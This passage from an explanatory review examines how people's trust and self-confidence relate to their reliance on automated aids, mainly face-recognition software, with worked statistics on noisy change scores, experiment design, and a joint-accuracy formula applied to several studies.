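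Regression to the mean can explain why 14 of the 30 people who distrusted the aid before that experiment trusted it afterwards. Suppose trust follows a bell curve, correlates 0.7 between the two questionnaires and doesn't change on average, and that on each questionnaire the 30 least trusting of the 160 people say they don't trust the aid. About 13 of the original 30 would then switch to trusting it, and about 13 of the other 130 would switch to distrusting it. The actual numbers were 14 and 6. The first is about what we should expect if using the aid had no effect on trust. The only hint of a real change is that fewer people than expected switched to distrusting it.

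### Why changes in ratings are noisy

Researchers often want to know more than the average change, such as whether the people whose trust rose most also improved most. This requires measuring how much each person changed, and two fairly good ratings can produce a poor measure of that.

The reliability of a rating can be written as the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences between them. If the ratings vary equally on both occasions and their errors are unrelated,

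reliability of the change = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

The numerator is the real variation in how much people changed, and the denominator is the total variation in the change scores, with a common factor cancelled from both. If each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the two ratings correlate at 0.7, the result is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Two thirds of the variation in the change scores is then noise, although only a fifth of the variation in each rating is.

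Officers' trust ratings differ mostly because of lasting differences between the officers, which affect the ratings both before and after the task. Subtracting an officer's first rating from the second removes the effect of those differences but leaves the errors from both ratings.

If a scale has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, like those in the 2024 experiment, and a reliability of 0.8, noise alone gives the change scores a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. An officer's rating could easily rise or fall by a point without her having changed her mind. Noise also weakens correlations. If real changes in trust correlated 0.5 with a perfectly measured outcome, these change scores would correlate with it at only about 0.29. A researcher who found no link between changes in trust and changes in performance would have to consider whether the ratings were too noisy to show one.

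Measurement error affects the average change much less, because errors in both directions mostly cancel over many people. If everyone's trust rose by exactly half a point, the correlation would equal the reliability, and the formula would give zero because people's changes would not differ. But the average rise would still be real and easy to detect. So the 2024 ratings are better evidence of a change in the group than of which people changed.

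### An experiment that would isolate the aid's effect

To find out how much of a rise is due to the aid, a researcher needs to know how much ratings would have risen without it. Everyone would first judge a block of faces alone, read the same description of the aid, see the same examples and answer the questions. The researcher would then assign people at random to a second block with the aid or without it, and ask everyone exactly the same questions again. The estimate is

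effect of the aid = average change in the aided group − average change in the unaided group.

If self-confidence rose by 0.36 points in the aided group and 0.30 in the unaided group, using the aid would account for only 0.06 points of the rise. Practice, recovery from a hard first block and regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes their effects. The subtraction might not remove the effect of participants guessing what the experimenters want, because people who have just used the aid may feel more pressure to praise it. It also would not remove response shift caused by the aid, for instance if the aid gave people a new idea of what good face matching looks like.

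The unaided group's trust ratings need careful interpretation, because these people would be rating an aid they had read about and seen in a few examples but never used. The comparison is still the right one, because it shows how trust changes when people only answer the question again a few minutes later.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the one in 2024. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.9 and correlate at 0.7, the experiment would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a point. That assumes the aid caused the whole rise. If it caused half, the experiment would need about 1,200 people per group. Comparing the second ratings after adjusting for the first, instead of subtracting one from the other, would reduce these numbers by about 15%.

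Carragher and Hancock had unaided groups, and the 2024 experiment had ratings before and after use, but neither had both. Colombatto and colleagues came closer to combining them by randomly assigning participants to receive advice or no advice, but their task was planning a camping trip, which differs greatly from matching faces.

I would also add a third block in which everyone works alone, because comparing the groups shows whether the aid raised self-confidence, but not whether people were right to feel more confident. If the aided group also matched faces better in this block, its higher self-ratings might be justified.

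### Rating trust more often

Ratings taken only before and after a task can't show how trust changed during it. An officer might rate her trust in the software at 8, drop to 4 when it accepts an obvious impostor, and return to 8 by the end of the week, so her before and after ratings would show no change.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports a temporary drop in trust in two studies of highly automated driving. Trust rose gradually during the first interactions, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the car kept driving without errors. In the second study, trust did not drop among people who had received more transparent information beforehand. Ratings taken only at the start and end would have missed both the drop and the fact that information could prevent it.

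Averaging more ratings also reduces noise. In the earlier example, averaging two ratings before use and two afterwards would raise the reliability of the change from 0.33 to 0.50 if the errors in all four were unrelated. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people remember their last rating and like to be consistent, which would make the errors related.

Asking people about their trust during a task interrupts it. Kohn and colleagues note that this can alter the task and make people perform worse, which is why researchers usually give the 12-item Jian checklist only at the end of a block. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version for repeated use. An even shorter method is to have people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since they last answered. This is quick, but it doesn't record how much their trust changed.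 Razin and Feigh also point out that scores on very short trust scales tend to vary a lot when people answer them repeatedly. Being asked every few minutes whether they trust a machine may also make people watch it more suspiciously.

### Watching what people do

Researchers can avoid interrupting people by recording their behaviour, such as whether they follow the aid's advice, how long they take to decide, or whether they check its answer first. These records cover every decision and don't require people to rate their own trust. But behaviour has other causes besides trust. An officer may hurry because the queue is long, for example, and Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people become more self-reliant when the risk is high.

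Checking the aid's answer can be a fairly direct sign of distrust, but only if checking has some downside, because otherwise a careful person would check even an aid she trusted completely. Researchers sometimes add a downside artificially, such as a 30-second delay for each check.

Ratings and behaviour can also give different results in the same experiment. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, showed 47 intensive-care doctors three patient cases with a simulated system's predictions of bacteria in the blood. Some doctors saw the measurements they normally use to assess a patient, and others saw the ones that most affected the algorithm's predictions. Doctors who saw their usual measurements rated their trust higher afterwards (p = 0.05), but how often doctors agreed with the system didn't differ between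 conditions.

This could mean that the display changed the doctors' attitudes without changing their decisions. But each doctor could agree at most three times, so the behavioural measure was very coarse. The evidence on ratings was borderline. The doctors also rated their trust only after using the system, so the ratings can't show whether it changed.

Behavioural measures need many decisions, particularly ones where the officer and the software disagree. When both would have given the same answer, a researcher cannot tell from her agreement whether she follows its advice. In 40 cases like those in the 2024 experiment, she might disagree with it about eight times. If she usually accepts its answer in 70% of disagreements, the share she accepts in a set of eight would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The researcher can count disagreements only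 if the officer answers before seeing the advice.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Neither ratings nor records of reliance can replace measured performance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) shows how far people's impressions can differ from their results. In this trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools.

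Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

These were estimates of how much AI had helped, not ratings of trust in its answers, but they show what a before-and-after comparison can miss. The two estimates differ by only four points, and the second is slightly more modest, so alone they would suggest that the developers started with a realistic view and refined it through use. Only the timings showed that AI had slowed them down. A developer does each task once, either with AI or without, so he never sees how long the same task would have taken the other way.

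The slowdown may no longer hold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which METR published in February 2026, gives early results from a follow-up. Returning developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. A returning developer who still believed that AI saved him 20% of his time would now be close to the estimate for his group, even if he had become no better at judging his own speed.

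METR also thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The missing tasks were therefore likely to be those where AI helped most. The face-matching experiment proposed above could have the same problem if it recruited officers who already depended on their software, since the most dependent might refuse to work a block without it.

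## How trust and self-confidence affect whether advice is accepted

A change in trust or self-confidence affects joint accuracy only if it changes what people do with the advice. According to the best-known account, published by Lee and Moray in 1994, people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to work by hand when they don't. Later experiments only partly support this rule, and suggest that people may decide case by case, depending on how sure they are of each answer.

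### Choosing between manual and automatic control

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, studied people running the simulated pasteurisation plant in which pump faults had lowered trust. The operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, so Lee and Moray could compare both ratings with how much work each operator left to the automation.

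Automatic control was strongly correlated with trust minus self-confidence, and Lee and Moray built a model around that difference. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, write it as

use(t) = φ × use(t − 1) + A₁ × (T − SC)(t) + A₂ × bias + noise.

Here use(t) is the percentage of automatic control at time t, and T − SC is relative trust. The bias term allows for operators who prefer manual control. The first term represents inertia by making current use depend partly on past use, whatever the operator now thinks of the automation.

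Suppose that φ is 0.8 and that each one-point change in relative trust immediately changes use of automatic control by 4 percentage points (both numbers are invented). If a pump fails and the operator's relative trust drops by 2 points and stays there, her use of automatic control falls by 8 percentage points on the first trial, by about 20 by the third, and eventually by 40. Someone who watched only the first trial after the fault would see a fifth of its eventual effect.

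Part of this inertia may come from the effort of switching. Patton notes that people who can choose between levels of automation tend to pick one and stay with it, but people with seven hours of training switched more often, partly because switching had become easier. A passport officer whose software shows SAME or DIFFERENT for every traveller has no controller to turn on or off. She makes a new decision for each traveller, though she could still fall into a habit of accepting the software's answer.

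If ratings of trust in the aid and self-confidence rise equally, predicted use of the aid doesn't change. Relative trust hardly changed in the 2024 face-matching experiment, so by this rule participants should have been about as willing to accept the aid's advice afterwards as before.

Patton's own three experiments support the rule. People managed a warehouse or picked out hostile ships, and could choose whether to use an automated aid. Those with more trust in the aid and less confidence in themselves used it more. In the second experiment, however, people gave their ratings only at the end, when they already knew how much they had used the aid.

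Trust alone only weakly predicts whether people use an aid. In the studies that Patton reviewed, the correlation between trust and use averaged about 0.15, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest correlation came from a study of six people. The lowest came from Lee and Moray's 1992 plant experiment, which yielded three slightly negative correlations among 18 operators. Correlations that small in so few people could easily be chance, but they fit the idea that trust predicts little until self-confidence is taken into account.

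### When both ratings are high

The rule treats people who rate both themselves and the aid 9 out of 10 the same as people who rate both 3. Williams and colleagues tested whether such people behave alike. Their 340 participants steered a penguin around obstacles in an online game, with an assistant that adjusted the mouse's sensitivity. Before each of ten games, participants chose whether to turn the assistant on, and after each game they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

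Williams and colleagues then fitted a model in which every player is always in one of four hidden states, each combining high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. The table gives the model's probability that a player in each state turns the assistant on.

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

By Lee and Moray's rule, players with high trust and low self-confidence should use the assistant most, but they used it only half the time. Players who rated both high used it far more than players who rated both low. If this is right, a person whose trust and self-confidence both rise may start to rely on an aid more, even if the gap between them hasn't changed.

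The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Williams and colleagues did not use the players' trust ratings to decide which hidden states counted as high trust. They relied partly on the known link between trust and reliance, so the model's link between the two is partly circular. When self-confidence is low, the two trust states lead to almost the same behaviour, so it is doubtful that they differ in trust. In the model, players with low trust and low self-confidence are nearly certain to move to high trust after a worse game and, with the assistant that slowed the mouse, after a better one too. Williams and colleagues explain that these players blame themselves for failure and credit the assistant with success. But if the two states are nearly the same, moving between them may not reflect much change in trust.

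The raw ratings are easier to interpret. Williams and colleagues split them at the median and found that players with high trust usually turned the assistant on, even if they also had high self-confidence. Among players with low trust, those with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to turn it on than those with high self-confidence. So self-confidence had some effect in the direction the rule predicts, but trust mattered more.

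Williams and colleagues also compared how well their hidden-state model and the rule predicted players' choices. When a game in which a player used the assistant was paired with one in which a player didn't, relative trust was higher in the first about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden-state model scored 72%, but it had 152 adjustable parameters and also used players' results and earlier choices. The comparison shows that the difference between the trust and self-confidence ratings is a poor predictor on its own. Lee and Moray had already allowed for this by including past use and personal bias in their full model, which the comparison didn't test.

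### Following an aid one trusts less than oneself

Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) tested the rule with an aid that gave advice, which the game assistant did not. Eighty students acted as factory inspectors, using the length of bars on a screen to decide whether to pass or reject each product. They first worked alone, then practised with an aid that showed "Pass" or "Sort out", and then judged 200 more products with it. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time, a figure converted from the published measure of sensitivity (how well they told good products from faulty ones).

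On a five-point scale, the students rated their confidence in their unaided decisions at 3.5. After practice, they rated their trust in the good aid at 3.4 and in the weak one at 2.5. Students with the weak aid followed some of its advice even though they trusted it less than themselves, and their accuracy fell to about 79%.

Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the rule fails, and they think people may treat the aid as a teammate. They cite a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer in which even experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices, while novices accepted no more than 40% of any adviser's suggestions. People may feel that they should not reject a helper completely, but that they should also contribute something themselves.

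This evidence counts against a strict all-or-nothing version of the rule. Lee and Moray's equation is more flexible because use rises gradually with relative trust. The students did follow the good aid more than the weak one. Following a weak aid sometimes can also be sensible. If a student can't tell whether a bar is too long, an aid that is right 70% of the time is better than guessing. The students' mistake was to follow the weak aid too often when they could have done better alone.

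Use of an aid seems to be more closely related to trust in it than to self-confidence. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students who trusted their aid more after practice tended to rely on it more, meaning that they followed its "Pass" advice more often (r = 0.31). They also tended to be better at telling good products from faulty ones with its help (r = 0.32). Self-confidence correlated with neither measure. Trust was not significantly related to following "Sort out" advice.

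However, these correlations combine students who had different aids. Those with the good aid trusted it more and followed it more, perhaps simply because they had seen it succeed. Based on the published means and standard deviations, this difference between the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.25 between trust and reliance, even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid. It would also produce a correlation of about 0.32 between trust and performance, which is all of the observed correlation. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that, among students with the same aid, those who trusted it more followed it more.

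It also does not rule out a modest effect of self-confidence. With 80 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 in either direction to be statistically significant. In the 2024 face-matching experiment, self-confidence correlated −0.17 with later improvement, and an effect of that size would probably have gone undetected here.

Half of the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. They followed the aid more than the others did, but did not trust it detectably more. In another experiment, where the aids' accuracy changed, people relied on them more when they were more accurate, but trust ratings stayed flat. People can apparently change how much they rely on an aid without changing how much they say they trust it.

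### Skill and changing one's mind

A much larger experiment found that people who had done well at a task were harder to persuade. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they saw a picture for 7 or 10 seconds. After making an initial decision, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

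In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as an effect of self-confidence, but they measured self-confidence by the practice score and did not ask people how confident they felt. The score also reflects skill, and a skilled person may keep her answer because she can see a detail such as the tail fin clearly, whatever she thinks of her general ability.

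The advice was right or wrong at random, apparently about half the time each, so it contradicted skilled participants as often as unskilled ones. More frequent agreement with the advice therefore can't explain why skilled participants changed fewer answers. Across all rounds with advice, people changed 23% of their answers. If they did so only when the advice contradicted them, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

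People followed a human analyst described as having extensive training equally often whatever their practice score, changing about 24% of their answers. If reliance were simply trust minus self-confidence, greater self-confidence should have reduced their reliance on this adviser too.

The evidence on trust is inconsistent. Horowitz and Kahn report that people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to follow its advice, and their graph of average switching rates broadly supports this. But in their regressions, which adjust for education, knowledge of AI and other factors, the coefficients for attitude to AI are negative, and one is significant at the 5% level. The attitude questions were also about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting or sinister, and not about whether this algorithm could recognise aircraft. People with above-average trust in AI followed the algorithm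 more if they read that it had completed extensive testing, while the description made less difference to the rest.

### How sure people are of one answer

Hua and colleagues measured people's confidence on each trial before giving advice, which neither of the last two experiments did. In their experiment with briefly shown faces, 129 people judged 78 pairs. They rated each first answer as a guess, probably right or definitely right. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. Everyone knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

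| First answer | Share of first answers | Accuracy | Changed to match the aid when it was right | Changed to match the aid when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 25.7% | 57.1% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 40.1% | 63.2% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 34.2% | 73.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

People changed guesses more than four times as often as answers they were definite about. Part of this difference must be because guesses were wrong more often, so the aid contradicted them more often. The percentages include pairs where the person and the aid already agreed and there was nothing to change.

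After a rough correction using the published counts, people gave up about 70% of their guesses, 45% of their "probably" answers and 28% of their "definitely" answers when the aid was right and contradicted them. These estimates could be off by several points, because Hua and colleagues don't give first-answer accuracy separately for the pairs the aid got wrong. Even so, people were more than twice as likely to give up a guess as a definite answer.

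People's confidence in their answer on a given trial was a poor reason to reject this aid's advice. When the aid contradicted a definite answer, it was right at least 80% of the time, yet people usually kept their own answer. Across all levels of confidence, when the aid contradicted them, people accepted about half of its correct advice and about 40% of its wrong advice, so they could only slightly distinguish good advice from bad.

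Advice also raised the share of "definitely" answers from 34.2% to 44.4%, mainly because people became more certain when the aid agreed with them. Much of this extra certainty was justified, since 87.1% of the "definitely" answers given after the advice were right, compared with 73.9% of those given before it.

Viewing time had a smaller effect. People changed 17.7% of their answers after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and 14.8% after seeing them for 10 seconds. The same people worked under both conditions in one session, so a single rating of their trust or self-confidence could not explain the difference. Their first answers were less accurate after the shorter view, so there were more mistakes for the aid to contradict.

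### Why a general rating may miss the decision

Suppose a passport officer believes that her software is right 90% of the time and that she is right 80% of the time. Based on these general beliefs, she should always accept its answer. But one traveller has a distinctive scar that also appears in his photograph, and she is 99% sure that he is the man in it. The next has grown a beard, and she is only 55% sure of her judgement. If the software contradicts her both times, she will probably overrule it about the first man and accept its answer about the second. She still compares the software with herself, as Lee and Moray proposed, but does so separately for each traveller.

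A general rating stays the same from one traveller to the next, so it can't predict which advice an officer will reject. It may not distinguish well between officers either. If officers' average confidence has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each officer's confidence varies between travellers with a standard deviation of 20 points, differences between officers account for only about 6% of the variation in confidence across all decisions.

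General ratings could still help predict how much of the software's advice an officer accepts in a year, because differences between individual travellers would mostly average out. This may be why relative trust had some predictive value in 2024, when Carragher and Hancock's team related it to improvement over 40 pairs of faces. A general rating of relative trust, or of trust alone, is unlikely to predict a single decision as well, because an officer who generally trusts her software may still doubt it when a photograph is old or blurred.

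Hua and colleagues' results fit this account but don't prove it. Their analysis of confidence was descriptive, and the table combines answers from different people. Some participants may have called almost everything a guess and also accepted advice readily, in which case a general rating might have predicted their behaviour as well as their confidence in each answer. The results include no trust or self-confidence questionnaire, so the two kinds of rating can't be compared in the same people. To test the account directly, researchers could collect both and check whether the same person gives up less certain answers more often than more certain ones, and whether general ratings improve that prediction.

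### Which comes first, trust or reliance

Even a strong correlation between trust and reliance would not show that trust makes people rely on an aid, because relying on it might increase their trust, as Sheridan suggested. In Williams and colleagues' game, players rated their trust about 29 points higher, on a 100-point scale, after games in which they had turned the assistant on, allowing for differences in performance and self-confidence. Players chose whether to use the assistant before they rated their trust, so using it may have raised their ratings, but they may also have used it because they already trusted it.

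Leaving an aid off can also keep trust from changing, because the user gets no further evidence about how well it works. If a player distrusts the assistant after one bad game and leaves it off, she may go on distrusting it even if it would now help her. Her low trust and low use would then reinforce each other.

A third factor can raise both trust and reliance. The aid's accuracy probably did so in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, where people trusted the more accurate aid more and relied on it more. Difficulty can also change reliance. Patton notes that people with too much to do may depend on automation just to keep up, whether or not they trust it.

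Trust may also have more effect on how carefully people check an aid than on whether they accept its advice. In the studies Patton collected, people who trusted automation more spent less time looking at it. The average correlation was −0.31, but it comes from only three correlations in two groups, of 35 and 6 people. If an officer trusts the software and so checks the faces less closely, but accepts an answer of SAME that she would have accepted anyway, her answers would not show that trust had affected her work.

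Measuring trust before people use an aid rules out only one of these explanations, because later use can't have caused an earlier rating. Patton cites several analyses in which an aid's reliability appeared to affect people's dependence on it partly through their trust. But the same correlations could arise if people first learned to depend on a reliable aid and then reported trusting it.

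## How accepting and overriding advice add up to joint accuracy

When a passport officer accepts or overrides her software's answer, she either ends up with the right answer or doesn't. If the only possible answers are SAME and DIFFERENT, three numbers determine how often she will be right. Let a be the aid's accuracy, c the share of its right answers that she accepts, and e the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. Then

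joint accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·e.

The term a·c covers the cases where the aid is right and she accepts its answer. The other term covers the cases where the aid is wrong and she overrides it, which always gives the right answer because there are only two options. In a multiple-choice test with five options, she would also have to pick the right one of the remaining four, so e would count only the errors she replaced with the right answer.

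### The break-even point

An officer who accepts everything has c = 1 and e = 0, and her joint accuracy equals the aid's. To do better than the aid, she has to correct more errors than she introduces:

(1 − a)·e > a·(1 − c).

In the 2024 face-matching experiment, participants on average overrode about 2.6 of the aid's 38 right answers and corrected about 1.1 of its 2 wrong ones. They got 35.4 + 1.1 = 36.5 pairs right out of 40, or 91.3%. To match the aid's 95% with the same number of corrections, they could have overridden no more than 1.1 of its right answers.

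The condition can also be written as a ratio:

e / (1 − c) > a / (1 − a).

For an aid that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so a person must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to do better than accepting everything. The 2024 participants overrode 55% of the wrong answers and 6.8% of the right ones, a ratio of about eight. They were fairly good at telling the two apart, but they fell short because the aid was so accurate. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that was between about 71% and 89% accurate, they would have done better than either the aid alone or they themselves without it.

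### More trust in a weak, a good and a nearly perfect aid

The table applies the formula to an officer who is right 82.2% of the time when working alone, like the average participant in 2024. Each column is a different aid. The second row assumes that she accepts and overrides every aid's answers at the 2024 rates.

| What the officer does | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 95% | Aid right 99% |
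|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Accepts 93% of right answers, corrects 55% of wrong ones | 77.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Accepts every answer | 60.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Makes the best possible use of the aid | 82.8% | 95.7% | 99.0% |

If greater trust makes her accept more answers of both kinds, it moves her down the first three rows. With the 60% aid, each step makes her less accurate. With the other two, each step makes her more accurate. In general, more trust helps if

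a × (rise in c) > (1 − a) × (fall in e).

When an aid is right 95% of the time, accepting one more percentage point of its right answers raises joint accuracy as much as correcting 19 more percentage points of its wrong answers. A user who accepts slightly more of the right answers could therefore become much worse at catching the aid's errors and still be right more often overall.

The last row comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of judgements under uncertainty. In this model, the officer forms an impression of how alike each pair of faces is, and some impressions are much clearer than others. She does best if she overrides the aid only when her impression is clear enough to outweigh the aid's record. With the 95% aid, that means overriding about 0.6% of its right answers and correcting about 25% of its wrong ones, which makes the officer and aid together 0.7 percentage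 points more accurate than the aid alone. With the 99% aid, even ideal judgement adds only about three right decisions in 10,000.

She could contribute most when the aid is about as accurate as she is. If both are right 82.2% of the time, ideal use of the aid would raise joint accuracy to about 88.5%. All these figures assume that her errors are unrelated to the aid's and that both kinds of error are equally bad. An airport for which missing an impostor is far worse than delaying an honest traveller would have to weight the two kinds separately.

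The break-even ratio rises steeply as the aid improves. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI alone and to lose when the AI was better. Gains were also larger in creating content than in making decisions. The formula does not cover writing, because a writer can keep half of a chatbot's paragraph and replace the rest. It does cover questions with a correct answer, where using generative AI can produce the same shortfall. For example, people who used ChatGPT on law school admission problems solved slightly fewer than ChatGPT did alone.

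### Five experiments with aids of different quality

Carragher and Hancock varied the aid while keeping the face test the same. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 with a simulated recognition system. The last column below, which is not from the paper, is halfway between the person's accuracy alone and the aid's. This is the accuracy to expect if a coin toss decided which answer counted on each pair.

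| Aid | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75.5% | 97.6% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 97.6% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy stated | 76.6% | 92.9% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 92.9% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Errors on easy faces | 75.3% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard faces | 76.5% | 90.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
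| Weak aid, accuracy stated | 73.9% | 54.8% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| Weak aid, accuracy not stated | 76.0% | 54.8% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

Every accurate aid improved people's performance, but every group using one still did worse than the aid alone. A more accurate aid did not reliably make the team more accurate. The 97.6% aid made about a quarter as many errors as the 90.5% aids, yet one of the groups using it scored less than a percentage point higher than the groups using the 90.5% aids.

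In the first experiment, a correct label from the aid raised accuracy on a pair by about 9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about 10, though only four pairs ever had wrong labels. The aid was right 41 times as often as it was wrong, so its errors lowered people's overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. People were less accurate than the aid mostly because they rejected some of its correct answers.

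The weak aid did not detectably lower accuracy. Carragher and Hancock suggest that participants could judge roughly how good their system was, even when told only that it would be right on "most" trials. Participants followed it much less often than if they had tossed a coin to decide whether to follow it, but they didn't necessarily ignore it. An aid that is right 55% of the time helps almost as often as it harms, so the two effects on average accuracy may largely have cancelled out.

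In the experiment on easy and hard errors, one aid made its eight errors on pairs that more than 89% of people had got right alone. Carragher and Hancock predicted that its users would catch these errors and outperform it. The users didn't, and they were no more accurate than people whose aid erred on the hardest pairs.

The formula suggests why. The easy-error group got about 69.6 of 84 pairs right. If they caught seven of the aid's eight errors, they must have overridden about 13 of its 76 right answers. The hard-error group got about 69.8 right, so if they caught only three errors, they overrode about nine right answers. The aid with easy errors was right about all the hardest faces, where people are most likely to think they see a mistake. The numbers of errors caught are guesses, but because the two groups scored about the same, a group that caught more errors must also have rejected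 more right answers.

### Measuring how efficiently people use an aid

Doing worse than an aid that is 97.6% accurate is weak evidence that people used it badly, because even ideal use could hardly have improved on the aid's accuracy. In 2017 work cited by Carragher and Hancock, Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with what they would achieve by following fixed statistical rules. An inefficient rule is to choose between the person's judgement and the aid's by coin toss. A better one is to always follow whichever of the two is more accurate. The most efficient is to weigh both judgements by how reliable each is and how clear the evidence is in each case.

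In the table, none of the six groups with accurate aids beat the coin toss by more than rounding error, though this doesn't mean that people chose at random. The coin toss matters only when the person and the aid disagree, so it amounts to accepting the aid's answer in half of the disagreements, whether or not it is right. Hua and colleagues' participants came close to that, accepting about half of the right advice that contradicted them and 40% of the wrong advice. The 2024 participants did better than the coin toss, with 91.3% accuracy against 88.6%.

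Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier data with more careful methods and reached a similar conclusion. They found aided performance consistent with some of the least efficient models of joint decision-making, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

### How a label changes a judgement

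A label tends to change both c and e, although the formula treats them as separate numbers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same. Some volunteers saw a label that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled as the same person, and half saw it labelled as different people.

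The label moved ratings by a full step on the scale. It changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called two faces the same, but did not make them any worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. This is evidence against an earlier idea that labels distract people from the faces. An officer who requires less resemblance accepts more of the software's correct SAME answers, but also more of its incorrect ones.

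Howard and colleagues call this shift in threshold a cognitive bias and think it may limit what people and algorithms achieve together. But using an aid as well as possible also involves changing the threshold. If software that is right 95% of the time shows SAME, the officer should require much stronger evidence before she disagrees. The shift was a mistake in this experiment because the labels were right only half the time, which the volunteers had no way of knowing. According to the same model, people in the 2024 experiment shifted their threshold only a third to a half as far as a 95% accurate aid justified.

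Before the task, Howard and colleagues asked each group of volunteers whether they trusted a computer, another human or themselves to identify a person. More volunteers trusted computers than other humans, but labels from the two sources had the same effect on their ratings. The volunteers answered the trust question only once, so the experiment can't show whether using the labels changed their trust.

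Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, came closer to showing how use changes reliance. Their labels were right on 60% of face pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. In all three experiments, people were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs. Kokje and colleagues summarise one part of the research in which people first completed a round where every label was right and they received feedback on their answers. Afterwards, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when some labels were wrong.

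During the flawless round, a was 1 and joint accuracy was c, so the best policy was to accept everything. Participants apparently learned to do this, which made them less accurate once the labels could be wrong. Kokje and colleagues interpret this as a rise in trust, but they infer trust from people's answers. The feedback could instead have made people less confident in themselves or given them a habit of agreeing.

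### When impostors are rare

In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs show two different people. At a border, almost everyone carries their own passport, so overall accuracy can be misleading. If one traveller in ten were an impostor, an officer who said SAME to everybody would be right 90% of the time but catch no impostors.

Mueller and colleagues asked people to judge 160 pairs, only 16 of which were mismatches. Participants judged each pair alone and then again after seeing the answer of a real recognition system. The researchers told them that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs, and it made no errors on these. Participants' accuracy improved when they saw its answers, but none of the 110 reached the 100% they could have had by copying them. Overriding an aid that makes no errors can only lower joint accuracy.

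One group of 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved about equally at telling matches from mismatches. But the group without scores was more inclined to say "match", so it missed more mismatches. Its confidence also rose by the same amount for every pair, including those with scores close to the borderline. People who saw scores changed their confidence less on such pairs.

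Mueller and colleagues conclude that computer answers shown without scores bias people towards "match". But the groups with and without scores took part in consecutive studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. In a further experiment, people who received no computer answers leaned towards "match" about as much as those who received answers without scores. So the rarity of mismatches may have caused the bias, the scores may have weakened it, and the answers without scores may have added little to it.

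Kokje and colleagues compared the rates directly, using blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of pairs were mismatches. Overall accuracy didn't differ detectably, but people were again more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. The blocks contained different faces, and the 5% block had only two mismatches, so a difference in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

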